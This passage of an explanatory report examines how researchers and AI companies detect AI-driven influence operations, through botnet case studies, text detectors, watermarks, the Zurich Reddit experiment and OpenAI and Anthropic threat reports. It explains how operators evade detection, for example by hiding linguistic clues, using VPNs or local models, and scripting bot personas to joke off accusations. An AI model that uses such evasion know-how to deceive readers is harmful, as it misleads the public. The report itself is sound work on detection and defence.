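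Adding control accounts can still overturn a finding. Earlier studies had suggested that different states' influence operations were coordinating with each other on Twitter. A 2025 study by Pantè and colleagues, cited by Iannucci and colleagues, found no statistical evidence of this once ordinary users were added to the comparison as controls.

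## Language models and the loss of text as evidence, from 2022

Identical posts were among the easiest signs of coordination to find. They became less common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because a language model can word the same complaint about a dam differently for each of 200 personas. Bad grammar and thin profiles also became less useful as clues, since a model can write fluently and fill in profile details. Clues that do not depend on the writing remained more useful.

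| Clue | What it could suggest | What language models changed |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text | One script behind many accounts | Each account can have its own wording |
| Poor grammar | A foreigner posing as a local | A model writes fluently in many languages |
| Thin profile | A persona made in a hurry | A model can supply a life story and plausible replies |
| Infrastructure | Websites or servers under common control | Little, because these traces do not depend on the text |
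| Account history | A sudden change of name, language or subject | Little, because the old records remain |
| Links between accounts | A group that follows and promotes itself | Little, except where the link was identical wording |

The first three clues were never strong evidence on their own, since many honest people write poor English or leave their profiles empty. But these clues have not disappeared. The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), found near-identical templates in the AI-written texts that operators spread in different languages.

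### The fox8 botnet

The first large discoveries of bots using language models depended on operators' carelessness. ChatGPT answers some requests with a stock refusal, and bots connected to it posted these refusals as tweets. Goldstein and Lohn (2023) report in *Finding Language Models in Influence Operations* that in April 2023 an anonymous researcher found thousands of accounts that had posted apologies for being unable to generate offensive content.

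Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found it in 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers, so even a phrase that seems to identify a bot did so for only about a quarter of the accounts they checked.

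Some of the likely bots repeatedly linked to the same three websites, including fox8.news, which is unrelated to the news outlet fox8.com. Yang and Menczer selected all 1,140 accounts in their results that linked to any of the three. The sites, whose domains were registered on 8 and 9 February 2023, shared an IP address, hid their owner's identity and prompted visitors to install suspicious software.

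The accounts also had unnaturally similar numbers of followers within the group, about 14 each, whereas follower counts among real users vary widely. A pair of fox8 accounts was about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as a pair of other accounts from the same search.

Individually, the accounts looked ordinary. Most were more than seven years old, and they posted a mix of original tweets, replies, retweets and stolen selfies. Botometer, with its threshold set at the middle of its scale, classified almost none of them as bots. The refusals led Yang and Menczer to the accounts, but they needed the websites and the links between accounts to show that they formed one botnet. It mainly promoted cryptocurrencies, so it was closer to commercial spam than to a political campaign.

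The count of 1,140 fox8 accounts is probably too low, because Yang and Menczer looked only at accounts that had posted the phrase. Refusals to write harmful content made up 81% of the 1,205 self-revealing tweets, but they are a skewed sample of the operator's requests because harmless requests rarely produce a refusal.

The same bias affects which operators are found. A search for refusals finds people who use a commercial model with safeguards and do not read what their accounts post. Goldstein and Lohn expected such campaigns to be among the lowest in quality and warned against generalising from them. The early finds proved that AI-driven botnets existed, but they were weak evidence of how many there were or how good the others might be.

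### How detectors of machine-written text work

Investigators who cannot rely on mistakes need to recognise machine-written text from the words alone. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and choosing one, usually a fairly likely one. A detector feeds the finished text to a model and measures how predictable each word was. GLTR, a tool from 2019, looks at how high each word stood in the model's list of predictions. Fast-DetectGPT, a later method, calculates

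d = (L − μ) / σ

Here L is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual words. The detector uses the model to generate alternatives for each word, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of L for those alternatives. Machine-written text tends to have a higher d, because people choose surprising words more often than models do.

Detection based on how predictable the words are works better on an essay than on a tweet, because one odd word hardly changes the average over 500 words but can decide the result for ten. Stock phrases are predictable no matter who writes them. In Yang and Menczer's tests, OpenAI's detector gave "thank you" and "amen" scores above 60 out of 100.

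The detector's website required at least 1,000 characters, but Yang and Menczer found a way to submit single tweets. They averaged the scores for each account and compared the 1,140 fox8 accounts with 1,140 human ones. The bots averaged 57.7 and the humans 48.6, and the best threshold, 52.7, gave an F1 of 0.84. Another detector, GPTZero, scored nearly all of the fox8 text close to zero, including the tweets that revealed they came from a language model.

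Yang and Menczer then applied the threshold of 52.7 to 1,986 accounts from a random sample of Twitter. It flagged 815, or 41%. They examined the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others scored high because of one or two very short tweets. These tools date from early 2023, but later ones also have few words to analyze in a short post.

Translation can lead investigators to miss machine-written posts or mistake a person's post for a machine's. When someone translates a machine-written post, the new words no longer follow the original model's choices. If a person writes a post in Polish and has software turn it into English, a detector may correctly find machine-written English even though every idea in it is the author's. Editing also removes some of the evidence with each word that a person changes. Yang and Menczer noted that OpenAI's detector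 was unreliable outside English, which limits its use against operations that target several countries.

### Watermarks

An AI company can make its text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before choosing each word, and then favours one of the halves. Anyone with the key can count the favoured words, which should make up about 50% of text without the watermark but might make up, say, 70% of watermarked text.

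| Text | Favoured words | Chance that unmarked text has at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 14 | About 6% |
| 200 words | 140 | Less than one in 100 million |
| 200 words, of which a person has replaced half | 120 | About 0.3% |

A short tweet resembles the first row. If a platform treated 14 favoured words out of 20 as proof, it would wrongly flag nearly 6,000 of every 100,000 such tweets written by people. In a long article, the watermark is close to conclusive, and it can still be detected after a fair amount of editing, though with much less certainty.

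Goldstein and Lohn point out that a company could give a suspicious user an individual watermark, which would identify both the model and the account that produced the text. This would be far more useful for attribution than a general detector. But the lack of a watermark is not evidence that a person wrote the text, because a watermark appears only in text from models whose companies add one, and many people run models on their own computers.

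### Honest people who write with AI

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether anyone was being deceived. It would flag the nurse in Porto but not the Internet Research Agency, whose staff typed their posts by hand.

Machine-written text becomes weaker evidence of an influence operation as more genuine users write with AI. Suppose 1% of the accounts in a discussion belong to an operation, and 60% of those accounts post machine-written text.

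| Genuine users who post machine-written text | Share of accounts with such text that belong to the operation |
|---|---|
| 2% | About 23% |
| 30% | About 2% |

Machine-written text is a useful reason to look more closely at an account in the first case, but it is nearly useless in the second, where it barely raises the chance that the account belongs to the operation above the 1% for an account picked at random. The detector makes no mistakes in either case. As more people use chatbots for ordinary writing, machine-written text becomes weaker evidence even if operators change nothing.

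### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Readers might still notice something software misses. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-driven accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, without telling them. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

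The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the accounts. Language models wrote all the comments, and a researcher read each one before it was posted to check that it was not harmful.

| Who replied | What the model had to work with | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised accounts | The post, plus the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as another model guessed them from earlier posts | 18% |
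| Generic accounts | The post | 17% |
| Community-aligned accounts | The post, and training on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Ordinary users | No model | 3% |

These results cover 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had commented on, because the researchers left out posts that were later deleted. The personalised accounts did about as well as the generic ones.

According to the summary, no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments. This is striking for a forum whose members argue closely over each other's words, but it is weaker evidence than a recognition test would give, because nobody asked readers to judge who was human. Anyone who suspected AI could have kept quiet or written privately to a moderator. The researcher who read each comment could also have filtered out odd ones.

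The accounts invented personal histories as well as arguments. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and a third as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts, and found that 43% contained first-person claims to an identity or experience. Readers could not have checked these claims from the text.

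Jaidka and Ahmed also compared the comments with people's counter-arguments on the forum. The AI-driven accounts appealed to authority more often, disagreed more, and relied more on outside sources than on experience. An analyst with all 1,500 comments may notice differences like these even when no single comment would look wrong to a reader.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the study as important. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Apart from its purpose, the experiment closely resembled an influence operation, and the public learned of it because the researchers disclosed it.

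### People and software against adaptive bots

Recognition of bots is easier to measure when researchers know which accounts are bots. In March 2026 La Gatta et al. published results from a five-day experiment on DartPost, a private platform that imitates ordinary social media. It had 305 accounts, 225 for paid participants in the United States and 80 for bots. The bots ran four campaigns, in favour of a wealth tax, a Medicare plan, genetically modified food and the government's response to COVID-19.

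The software that controlled the bots had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). It earned rewards when bots gained followers or changed opinions, and penalties when an automatic detector suspended them. The experiment tests people and detectors against bots that change their behaviour, but it is only indirect evidence about AI-driven accounts because no language model chose the bots' actions.

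At the end of each day, participants listed the accounts they suspected, with a bonus for accuracy but no feedback. Only 86 of the 225 participants were active, and only 32 took part every day. Nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots, and participants did not improve over the five days. Reports were more reliable when participants agreed. Of the accounts with one report, 47% were bots, compared with 86% of those with exactly four, although there were only seven of the latter.

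La Gatta et al. compared these reports with detectors and with teams of both. They had retrained the detectors on accounts from the experiment.

| Method | Flags that were right | Bots caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any report by a participant | 57.5% | 52.5% | 0.55 |
| Reports weighted by each person's accuracy | 67.2% | 51.3% | 0.58 |
| Best single detector, a retrained language model | 70.9% | 79.3% | 0.75 |
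| Several detectors combined | 83.1% | 67.5% | 0.75 |
| Detectors combined with participants' reports | 87.1% | 67.5% | 0.76 |

The weighted result in the second row overstates the participants' accuracy, because La Gatta et al. weighted each person's reports by their accuracy in the same experiment. A platform would have to learn who was reliable from earlier cases. Without weights, the reports were only a little better than guessing. One detector that had not been retrained flagged every account as a bot and was right 51.3% of the time, so about half of the scored accounts must have been bots. Its F1 was 0.68, higher than the participants', which is a reason to distrust F1 when bots are so common.

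Adding people to the combined detectors improved precision by four percentage points. Both the mixed team and the detectors alone caught about 54 bots, and the figures imply that adding people reduced the number of accounts wrongly flagged from about 11 to about 8. A difference of three accounts is weak evidence that mixed teams work best. La Gatta et al. report an even higher F1 of 0.80 for another way of combining votes, but the precision and recall they report for it give an F1 of only 0.74.

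The team in the last row wrongly flagged about 10% of the human accounts as bots. If 1% of accounts on a real platform were bots of this kind, only about 6% of the accounts the team flagged would be bots. Such a team could still help moderators decide which accounts to examine first.

### TRACE-Bot's accuracy at realistic base rates

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, built a detector specifically for bots that write with language models. It combines three types of signal:

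- **Profile.** GPT-2, an older language model, turns the name, description and other profile text into numbers. The detector adds figures such as the number of followers and the account's settings.
- **Behaviour.** The detector writes an account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a retweet and P for a reply. It then compresses the string as a computer would compress a file. A repetitive history shrinks more than a varied one.
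- **Text.** GLTR and Fast-DetectGPT score every tweet, and the detector uses the average, the spread, the extremes and the share of high scores.

TRACE-Bot uses a small neural network to classify accounts as bots or humans from these signals. Wang and colleagues trained and tested it on two collections. Fox8-23 contains the 1,140 fox8 bots and the 1,140 human accounts that Yang and Menczer had compared with them. BotSim-24 contains 1,000 genuine users and 1,906 bots whose activity came from a simulation. TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.5% of the test accounts in Fox8-23 and 97.5% in BotSim-24.

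The Fox8-23 test set had 228 bots and 228 humans. The published precision and recall imply that TRACE-Bot caught 225 bots and wrongly flagged four humans, a false positive rate of about 1.8%. These rates would give the following results for 100,000 accounts.

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,753 | About 5% |
| 1% | 987 | 1,737 | About 36% |
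| 5% | 4,934 | 1,667 | About 75% |

Four mistakes among 228 humans are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 4.4%. At a base rate of 1%, the share of correct flags could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 67%.

All of this assumes that TRACE-Bot would do as well on a live platform, which is doubtful. Researchers collected the human tweets in Fox8-23 years before ChatGPT existed, while the bots' tweets date from 2023 and are mostly about cryptocurrencies. A detector could separate the two groups by period and subject, much as Hays and colleagues separated the accounts in an older collection by the word "earthquake". TRACE-Bot has also never had to classify a genuine user who writes with ChatGPT, because the human tweets are too old to include one.

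Wang and colleagues' tests suggest that what the accounts wrote added little to TRACE-Bot's accuracy. When they removed the text signals, accuracy on Fox8-23 fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, a difference of two accounts, and accuracy on BotSim-24 rose from 97.5% to 98.5%. Profile data alone matched the full detector on Fox8-23 and beat it on BotSim-24, with 99.0%. These results are good evidence that these particular bots had distinctive profiles, but they do little to show that anyone can recognise AI-driven accounts by what they write.

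### Cheap content and quieter accounts

Analysts disagree about how operators have used the new tools. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine operations and concluded that AI had made them faster and larger but not better. The operators produced stiff video presenters, clumsy scripts and templated websites, and most reached few real people.

These operations also left plenty of evidence. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, sometimes published its instructions to the AI inside the articles. A network very likely based in China recycled stories from the state broadcaster CGTN and left CGTN's logo on some pictures. The code of one of the network's sites included an image address that appeared to contain the prompt for an AI-generated logo.

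An operation with low engagement can still have a large audience. Shadow Play, a group of pro-China YouTube channels in Graphika's sample, had 120 million views, although its videos drew few genuine comments. Public view counts cannot show how many of those views came from people who paid attention.

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* describes a different trend. The company used machine learning to find deceptive pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, between 5,000 and 11,000 a year for each country. The accounts halved their output and posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russia ones went quiet for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep. Operators reused old accounts for new campaigns. The typical pro-Russia account went from using two languages to six.

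Graphika and Two Six both sell analysis of influence operations. Graphika's conclusion that earlier fears were overstated does not obviously help it sell that analysis. Two Six has more to gain from its finding, because clients need specialists more if fake accounts are becoming harder to spot. It provides the full report only on request.

The two findings are compatible because the firms looked at different things. Graphika chose operations that researchers had already exposed, which favours careless ones, and judged mainly their websites, images and videos. Two Six measured how accounts behaved on one platform. An operator could post fewer messages, more slowly, and still attach a poorly made cartoon. Both firms found that most of the material got little response, though Two Six counted about 15 pro-Russia accounts each year with tens of thousands of followers and real engagement.

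The EEAS, which is outside the industry, found AI in 147 of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025, up from 41 the year before, and judged much of the material to be of low quality. This partly supports Graphika's findings on content, but the EEAS describes its cases as a selective sample. Crude AI material is also the easiest to recognise, so the count could be missing well-written text.

Two Six's trend could have causes other than a change of tactics. On average, 14% of the accounts its models flagged were false positives. If the models wrongly flagged more genuine supporters of Russia in later years, that alone would make the group seem more human. X may also have removed the busiest bots and left the quieter ones. Two Six leaves out accounts that post only about another country's politics, and these may be the best disguised.

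AI's role in this trend is also inferred. Two Six says the accounts are "probably" using AI for translation, but only 10% of the group's posts in 2026 contained original content, so some accounts may look multilingual because they share other people's posts. Researchers cannot settle this with public data, but a company whose model did the translating could look for the prompts.

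## What AI companies can see: threat reports from 2024 onward

In May 2024, OpenAI published its first report on covert influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*. It covered five operations, all of which mixed AI-generated text with other material. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that the operators' main difficulty was getting their material in front of people in a credible way.

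By October 2026 OpenAI had exposed 30 operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published threat reports since March 2025. The latest, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September and describes nine influence operations.

### What prompts can reveal

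An AI company may see operators planning an influence operation, while a platform usually sees it once the posts are circulating. This matters because the posts often look harmless. At an OpenAI event, Nimmo said that most of what Russian trolls posted, long before AI, was neither false nor especially hateful. A reader can learn little about the writer from a post like "I like this candidate", but an AI company may learn a great deal from the request that produced it.

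| Evidence | What it can show | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The purpose of a text, and any wish to hide its origin | A novelist, or a researcher testing the model |
| Language of the prompts | The operator's own language | An emigrant, or a speaker in another country |
| Uploaded work reports | Staff, targets, methods and the existence of a boss | Employees who exaggerate their success |
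| Requests for batches of comments | One person preparing many voices | A press officer drafting posts for one official account |
| Generated text that matches public posts | Which accounts used the text | The user pasted in a post that was already public |

An Anthropic user asked Claude for Kenyan political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous grassroots comments. Many of the tweets praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anyone who saw the request would know the tweets were not spontaneous, though other people using the same hashtags may have been sincere.

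The language of a prompt can contradict an operator's cover story. In February 2026, OpenAI described users who sent emails to Americans in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Hong Kong, and mostly worked during mainland office hours.

Matching text to a public post is stronger evidence, but the order matters. If ChatGPT writes a 40-word comment for a user at 10:00 and an account posts it word for word at 10:20, the text almost certainly came from that user. If the post appeared first, the user may only have wanted a translation. A match on a short comment such as "well said" proves nothing, because thousands of people write the same words.

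The most useful matches connect accounts that have no visible relationship. In the same report, OpenAI linked a group of ChatGPT users to Rybar, a network of Russian origin that posts under its own name. These users also generated batches of short comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram accounts that had no overt connection to Rybar and seemed to be in different parts of the world.

### From a suspicious account to a published attribution

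Anthropic found seven of its nine cases through its own detection systems or investigations. The other two began with tips, one from OpenAI and one from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner.

Investigators then have to decide whether the activity is abuse. A campaign manager who wants 20 versions of a slogan may be doing ordinary political work, and a speaker at the OpenAI event said such decisions take a lot of human judgment. If the activity looks deceptive, investigators search for other accounts under the same control. In a Bangladeshi case, one person had rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

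Anthropic's own records end when the text leaves its service. To learn what happened next, it relies on public sources, published reporting and data from other companies. It bans the accounts, uses what it has learned to develop new detection methods, and shares technical indicators such as website addresses. A company can ban an account without knowing who is behind it, just as Facebook removed Pages in 2018 without naming an operator.

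In one Anthropic case, investigators connected a single Claude account, which was producing political articles in a fixed, computer-readable format, to about 70 supposed local news sites. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. They all ran from one hosting setup, and their domains had been registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

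Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, but could not identify its clients. It suspected that some of them had an interest in the Congolese conflict, partly because 318 articles dealt with Congo. Those articles were less than 4% of the total, which makes them weak evidence. Most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in its first weeks had ties to Congo, which is somewhat better evidence. Anthropic found no sign that a government had directed the work.

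### Influence as a service

Anthropic had already described a commercial operation of this kind in its first threat report, in March 2025. The operator ran more than 100 personas for several campaigns. Candid.Technology reported that Claude wrote the personas' posts and decided when each one would comment on, like or share posts from the real accounts the operator was targeting.

The operation kept a record of each persona's characteristics, past activity and themes. The operator had instructed each persona to reply with humour or sarcasm if someone accused it of being a bot, anticipating that many readers would take a good joke as a sign that a human was writing.

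These accounts were AI-driven in both senses, because a language model chose their words and their actions. A search for synchronised posting might have missed them, since each persona had its own history and reacted to other people's posts, but Anthropic could see the instructions that all the accounts shared.

Anthropic identified at least four campaigns. It considered the activity consistent with state-sponsored campaigns but found no link to a state. This similarity is weak evidence of state sponsorship, because a firm for hire can use the same personas and software for any client.

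### The International Burke Institute

In August 2026 OpenAI exposed an operation promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. The investigation began with social media posts that ChatGPT had written. The users behind the posts wrote prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. They connected through VPNs, services that conceal a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia.

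OpenAI found the resulting posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some accounts had the institute's name and logo. Others appeared to belong to ordinary people but did little except post the institute's articles.

Two of the users worked on other projects. One wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. The other made logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and kept asking for summaries of their activity in Russian. A media analyst might want such summaries, but would have no reason to design the channels' logos.

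OpenAI's models had not written the articles on the institute's website, so the investigators relied on the public text. One article about Germany calls the coalition of Social Democrats, liberals and Greens "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the "traffic light" coalition because of the parties' colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages. An English or German writer would be very unlikely to use that word.

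This is good evidence that someone machine-translated the article from a Slavic language, but weaker evidence about who ran the website. Nearly all the articles OpenAI sampled were copies, so the institute could also have taken a Russian article from elsewhere and translated it.

Some of the copies named the wrong author. The website attributed a report on migration to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and used her photograph. One of the report's real authors is Kate Hooper. OpenAI interpreted such errors as an attempt to obscure where the articles came from, but in this case somebody may have confused two people with similar names.

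The institute's list of experts was also at least partly false. It included three or more current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. This check did not depend on OpenAI's data.

| What OpenAI observed | What it inferred | What remained open |
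|---|---|---|
| Prompts in Russian, sent through VPNs | The users were very likely in Russia | Who employed them |
| Generated text on the institute's own accounts and on others | The users were promoting the institute covertly | Whether they also ran its website |
| "Svetofor coalition" | A Slavic text, translated by machine | Who wrote the original |
| 34 copied articles out of 36 | An attempt to make the website look credible | Who copied them |
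| Traces of real people in Israel representing the institute | Nothing about their role | Whether they knew about the users in Russia |

The evidence linking the ChatGPT users to the institute is stronger than if they had only shared its articles, because text they generated appeared on the institute's official Substack account. They either had access to the account or supplied text to someone who did. But a contractor hired to run the institute's publicity would also have had that access.

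The people in Israel may have been partners, employees or victims of the deception, or they may have founded the institute and hired help in Russia. OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to the Russian government.

The political content is not conclusive either. The institute published a "sovereignty index" that, according to OpenAI, cast Russia in a favourable light, along with hostile reports on countries that support Ukraine. Yet one of its articles gave the United States the highest sovereignty score in the world, so the index evidently did not just rank Russia first. People outside the Russian state also hold views favourable to Russia and hostile to Ukraine's supporters.

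### Operators' own reports to their superiors

In OpenAI's February 2026 case, a user's status reports revealed details that posts and prompts for comments could not. The user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit regular reports on what the Chinese called "cyber special operations", which suggested that the operation against the prime minister had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

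Public posts criticising a prime minister could come from Chinese officials, Japanese voters or both. In this case OpenAI saw a written plan, and later an indication that somebody had carried it out. The reports also described dozens of tactics, such as making false complaints to get critics' accounts suspended, forging documents, and impersonating American officials to intimidate dissidents. An outsider who found one forged document would have had no reason to connect it with a mass of complaints on another platform.

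OpenAI searched public sources and found activity consistent with some of these tactics. Such matches are stronger evidence when the claim is specific. Critics of the Chinese government have long faced online harassment, so a claim of harassing them will nearly always match something. Checking a claim about a particular forged document would be a much better test. The figures for staff and fake accounts are even harder to verify, because public posts don't show how many people work in an office.

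Employees also have a motive to exaggerate. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* disclosed another operation that had used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports. The users behind "Dark Clark", as OpenAI called it, appeared to be in Russia and targeted Latin America. They took credit for events they had not caused, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

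The same reports described a research organisation called the Social Research Center. In public, it studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russians seemed to control it through Mia Clark, a director they had invented. OpenAI inferred this control from discussions of wages, hiring and firing (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). Someone who only watched the centre or worked for it would be unlikely to make those decisions.

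OpenAI concluded that the centre's local employees did not know they were working for Russians. They interviewed experts and wrote reports in good faith, and most of the centre's material appears to have been their own original work. None of the methods for examining accounts or text would have marked them as deceptive, because they were real people who believed in what they were doing. OpenAI inferred that they did not know, and interviews with them could test this.

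OpenAI noted that the users asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group's influence operations, "far more" than about any other Russian organisation, though it did not attribute the activity to a Russian agency. The users may have worked for Politology, but people also look up rivals, clients and organisations in the news.

The same disclosure covered an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI thought the operation resembled the work of a firm for hire but could not identify the firm.

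### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. The scale measures how far a message spreads beyond where the operator first posted it.

| Category | How far the message spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Tweets about Kenyan politics |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several | The Iranian operation's social media comments |
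| Three | Several platforms, with signs of a genuine audience | The International Burke Institute, at the lower end |
| Four | Established media outlets | The Iranian operation's articles |
| Five | Prominent people respond or repeat it | The Russian operation in Latin America |
| Six | A change of policy, violence or other concrete action | None of the cases here |

None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. The Latin American operation was the first that OpenAI placed in Category Five. Its users claimed to have emailed schools in Lima in May 2026, posing as the regional education authority and telling the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera is a nationalist leader whom many Ukrainians admire and many Poles revile because his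 movement killed Polish civilians.

A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament proposed banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. The event and the politician's response are on public record, but the claim that an email caused them comes from the operators, who also took credit for things they had not done. OpenAI treated the story as a Russian fake and may have had further evidence. Based on the public evidence, the rating depends partly on trusting the operators.

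The scale records the furthest point a message reached, but not how many people saw it or changed their minds because of it. A story that few people read can score Five because a politician reacted to it, and so rank above a video with millions of views that scored One because it never left its original community.

Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's finding that operations that get material into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. If reach is measured on the Breakout Scale, this is partly true by definition, because appearing in established media puts an operation in Category Four.

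OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a batch of AI-generated posts in which some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI thought the difference was probably due mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. The posts' wording varied and may have had some effect, but the writer and the model were the same.

### Nine operations that used Claude

The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involve governments, supporters of political parties and private firms. The evidence for attribution varies widely from case to case.

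| Operation | Whom Anthropic connected it to | Main evidence it published | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio and news in the Central African Republic | Politology | Investigation by All Eyes on Wagner | Four |
| About 70 fake news sites | LKM Company, France | Shared hosting and registrations | Two |
| Fake accounts and voter profiles in Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, Turkey | "Clear links" that it did not describe | Two |
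| Articles and broadcasts for Russian state media | Staff and contractors of the outlets | Generated text that matched published text | None given |
| Iranian propaganda plans | Three Iranian state institutions | Users named their employers and roles | Three |
| Fabricated news in Bangladesh | One person in Gaibandha District | The person's own software and messages | Three |
| Messages to Iranians at home and abroad | People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group | At least four users worked for its media | Two |
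| Batches of tweets in Kenya | Nobody identified | Shared template with retail advertising | One |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | A planning file that named its recipients | Three |

The Iranian users hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers but told Claude where they worked. Anthropic confirmed several of their roles from public sources, and some of the documents had the institutions' official footers. The users could have lied about their employers, but it is hard to see what they would have gained.

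The match with Russian state media is also strong, because Sputnik Africa published a post on X that was identical to text Claude had written. This establishes that the outlet used the text, but Anthropic could not determine how much of Sputnik's output came from Claude.

Anthropic's conclusion that the operation in the Central African Republic was state-directed depends on two steps. Anthropic connected the user, a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, to Politology, and others had assessed Politology to be under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service since late 2023. All Eyes on Wagner supplied the original tip and confirmed who the people were, so the tip and the confirmation are not independent. Anthropic's records of contracts, scripts and instructions add separate evidence of how the work was organised.

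Anthropic linked the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to Emirati officials with high confidence. The user's planning file named senior officials as the intended readers, but a consultant hoping to win a contract might write the same thing. Anthropic also said the user had paid for the social media accounts that spread the material, but it did not publish the evidence, which might show whether the money came from the state.

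In the Bangladeshi case, a program called "fake_news_3.py" produced batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts in favour of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. The person behind it wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", which is unusually direct evidence of deceit. Anthropic found no proof that the party had ordered or paid for the work, and did not treat the political benefit to the party as evidence that it had.

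The campaign by the People's Mojahedin would have been especially hard to detect from outside. One user had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then talk to the activist's contacts in his style, from a copy of his account. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an impersonator. Someone who checked the activist's name, history and opinions would have found them genuine.

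The categories in the table are not strictly comparable with OpenAI's. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they had spread beyond the accounts that posted them. OpenAI describes Category Three as requiring some sign of a genuine audience, so by its description the operation seems closer to Category Two.

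### What the reports leave out

Each company sees only what operators do with its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model. Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing information. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had also disrupted an actor Anthropic had exposed.

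Exchanges do not help when operators download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, because no outside company receives the prompts. The Chinese reports in the February 2026 case described models running locally, and OpenAI learned of them only because the user also brought the reports to ChatGPT for editing. If the user had edited the reports with a local model, OpenAI would not have seen them.

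Threat reports therefore over-represent operators who are careless or who badly want a particular commercial model. Operators who read the reports may also become more careful. The promoters of the Burke Institute used VPNs to hide their location from OpenAI, but still wrote their prompts in Russian. Now that such cases are well known, operators can write their prompts in English and leave out their employer's name.

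Outsiders can check some of the evidence by comparing the institute's articles with the originals or looking up the domains in Anthropic's lists. But they cannot see the prompts, login records or internal reports that connect the public material to a country or an employer.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. Nine operations in about eight months are therefore weak evidence of how common such operations are, or whether they are increasing. Neither its September report nor OpenAI's August report gives how many users investigators suspected and then cleared, so outsiders cannot calculate a false positive rate.

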